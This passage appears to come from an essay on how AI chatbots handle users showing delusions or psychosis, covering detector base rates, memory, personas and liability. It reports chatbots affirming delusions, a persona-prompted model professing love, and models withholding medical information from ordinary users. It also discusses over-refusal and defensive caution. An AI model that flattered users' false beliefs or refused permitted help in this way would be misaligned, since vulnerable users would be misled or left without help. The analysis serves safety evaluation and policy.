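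Identifying teenagers correctly is not enough if the teenage version is unsafe. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media gave the product that rating in October 2026 after it failed in five key areas. The protections OpenAI listed in January mainly restrict sensitive content, such as violent role play and depictions of self-harm. They may therefore miss a reply that confirms a 15-year-old's suspicion of her parents but contains no such content.

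Parents who link their account to a child's can set quiet hours, switch off memory and receive alerts about acute distress. These controls help when a parent knows about the account and the child trusts the parent, but they help much less when the child has a delusion about that parent.

### Breaks, memory and persona

ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after long use. In DelusionEval, adding 100 earlier messages raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points, even after accounting for similar replies earlier in the conversation. A break might therefore reduce the risk somewhat if the user then started a new conversation, but if they resumed the old one, the earlier messages would still be in the model's context. A user in a manic episode can also easily dismiss the reminder.

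Limiting memory would stop a chatbot from carrying a user's delusion into each new conversation. But OpenAI's system for detecting gradual risks needs information from earlier chats, so a company that erased everything would lose some warning signs. A better design would keep a temporary record that a user had seemed unwell, without feeding the user's theories back to the model as facts.

A persona can make a model more likely to go along with a user's false beliefs. In Nicholls and colleagues' study, Grok 4.1 Fast at first told a user that it had no emotions and did not return his love. When the researchers called it "Anima" and mentioned shared discoveries, it said it chose him back. This was an informal variation on one prompt, but it suggests that a company should retest its safeguards with every persona it offers.

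Tests without these features may underestimate the danger. GPT-4o gave delusional replies 50% of the time in DelusionEval, compared with a rate of 86% in the original conversations, most of which came from the same model. Much of the gap comes from how Moore and colleagues selected the conversations, but missing memories and system prompts may explain some of it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) adds that researchers almost never test the chat apps people actually use.

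### How many warnings would be wrong

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% expressed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. The groups overlap. Raicu noted that Sam Altman had recently given the number of weekly users as 800 million, so 0.07% would be 560,000 people. By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

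The estimate does not mean that 560,000 people had a psychotic illness, or that ChatGPT made them ill. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that the figure cannot be used to distinguish psychosis from delusions associated with AI. OpenAI also warned that its estimate might change substantially as its methods improved.

Suppose OpenAI had a detector with 95% sensitivity, meaning that it flagged 95% of the users who showed these signs. Suppose it also had 99% specificity, meaning that it correctly ignored 99% of everyone else. Its results in one week would be:

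| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shows signs (560,000) | 532,000 | 28,000 |
| Does not (799,440,000) | 7,994,400 | 791,445,600 |

Only 6% of the detector's roughly 8.5 million flags would be right. Although the detector is accurate, unaffected users are so numerous that a 1% error rate among them produces 15 wrong flags for every right one. This hypothetical detector would flag more than 1% of all users, so OpenAI's own method must be more selective or correct for its errors.

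A company should therefore automate only responses that help one affected user more than they harm 15 others. A careful reply easily meets this standard, because asking users how they are sleeping does most of them little harm. Routing the conversation to a safer model, suggesting a break and displaying a helpline also seem acceptable.

Such a flag alone would not justify telling the user that he is psychotic, closing his account, or contacting the police or a relative he had not nominated. An alert to a trusted contact is less intrusive because the user agreed to it in advance. But if 15 of 16 alerts were false, contacts would soon ignore them, so it makes sense for OpenAI to have people review each case first.

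Reviewing every flag would be impractical, since at five minutes each it would take nearly 18,000 full-time employees. A second automated check could reduce the number of flags. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 86% of the remaining flags would be correct, although it would miss another 27,000 affected users. In practice the mistakes would be related, since both checks could easily wrongly flag the same novelist's draft.

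### The costs of caution

All these systems require the company to examine private conversations, and some require employees to read them. The Pulitzer Center's report quotes a woman who felt she had read people's diaries for a living. Users who expect their conversations to be examined may stop confiding in the chatbot, including some who would have received help.

Adults are entitled to hold unusual beliefs and to make bad decisions. A chatbot that treats every vision as a symptom insults religious users. Doubting every suspicion would also fail users who are right, such as a woman whose husband really is tracking her phone. A careful reply reduces this problem because it responds to the evidence and the user's distress without requiring a diagnosis.

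Some users would lose support they value. A lonely person may have nobody else to talk to at night, and a sudden refusal could feel like abandonment. Refusals seem fairly rare in these tests. Anthropic's models refused fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests on suicide and self-harm, while Moore and colleagues classified 5.4% of replies as refusals. But a company worried about lawsuits could easily make its chatbot refuse more often.

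Gringras argues in *Defensive AI* that such caution can itself create liability. He tested six models and found that they gave people who seemed to be physicians medical information that they withheld from ordinary users. A woman with symptoms of a brain tumour might hear that headaches are common, feel reassured and not see a doctor.

His main legal argument is that a company that chooses to answer medical questions has undertaken to help. He compares the chatbot to the department store in *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros.* (1935). Staff there moved a sick woman to an infirmary and left her for six hours, where nobody who might have called for help could see her, and she died. He adds that a safer design already exists, because the same model gives physicians the full answer.

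The argument is persuasive for false reassurance but weaker for an outright refusal. A user who is told "I can't help with that" knows he still needs an answer, so he may be no worse off than before he asked. The claim would be stronger if a companion chatbot had encouraged him to rely on it for months and then stopped replying during a crisis.

*Zelenko* also applies to the opposite fault, in which a chatbot recognises psychosis and offers comfort but never suggests turning to another person. Such a chatbot may keep the user away from people who could help. This description fits GPT-5.1's behaviour in the test by Sterna and colleagues better than it fits a refusal. Courts have not yet accepted this extension of the case to chatbots.

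### What a reasonable company would do

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. A company can apply this test to each safeguard separately. Affirming a delusion can lead to death, so cheap precautions are worth taking even when the probability is small.

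On the evidence available in December 2026, a reasonable company would train its model not to endorse any user's unfounded suspicions, whether or not the user is ill. It would test long conversations in the app itself, with memory and personas switched on, and have outsiders repeat the tests. It would also measure unnecessary refusals, because a model that refused everyone would get a perfect score on a test of harmful agreement alone.

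The company would then match its response to the strength of the warning signs. If the signs were weak, the chatbot would reply more carefully or the company would switch to a safer model. If they recurred, the chatbot would advise the user to step away and talk to someone, and would use stored memories less. A threat to life would go to a trained reviewer, who could alert a contact the user had chosen or, in an emergency, the authorities. The company would also have to meet any further duties under crisis statutes or the law on protecting third parties.

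What counts as reasonable also changes over time. Nicholls and colleagues argue that the safer models they tested in December 2025 set a standard that other developers should now meet. Their recommendation is not legally binding, but it makes it harder for a company to claim in 2026 that nobody could have built a less sycophantic chatbot.

The small company with the "supportive friend" may not be able to retrain its model or hire reviewers, but it can choose a safer model. If its model confirmed delusions in half of its replies, adding a warning to the system prompt would not be a reasonable substitute for choosing a safer one.
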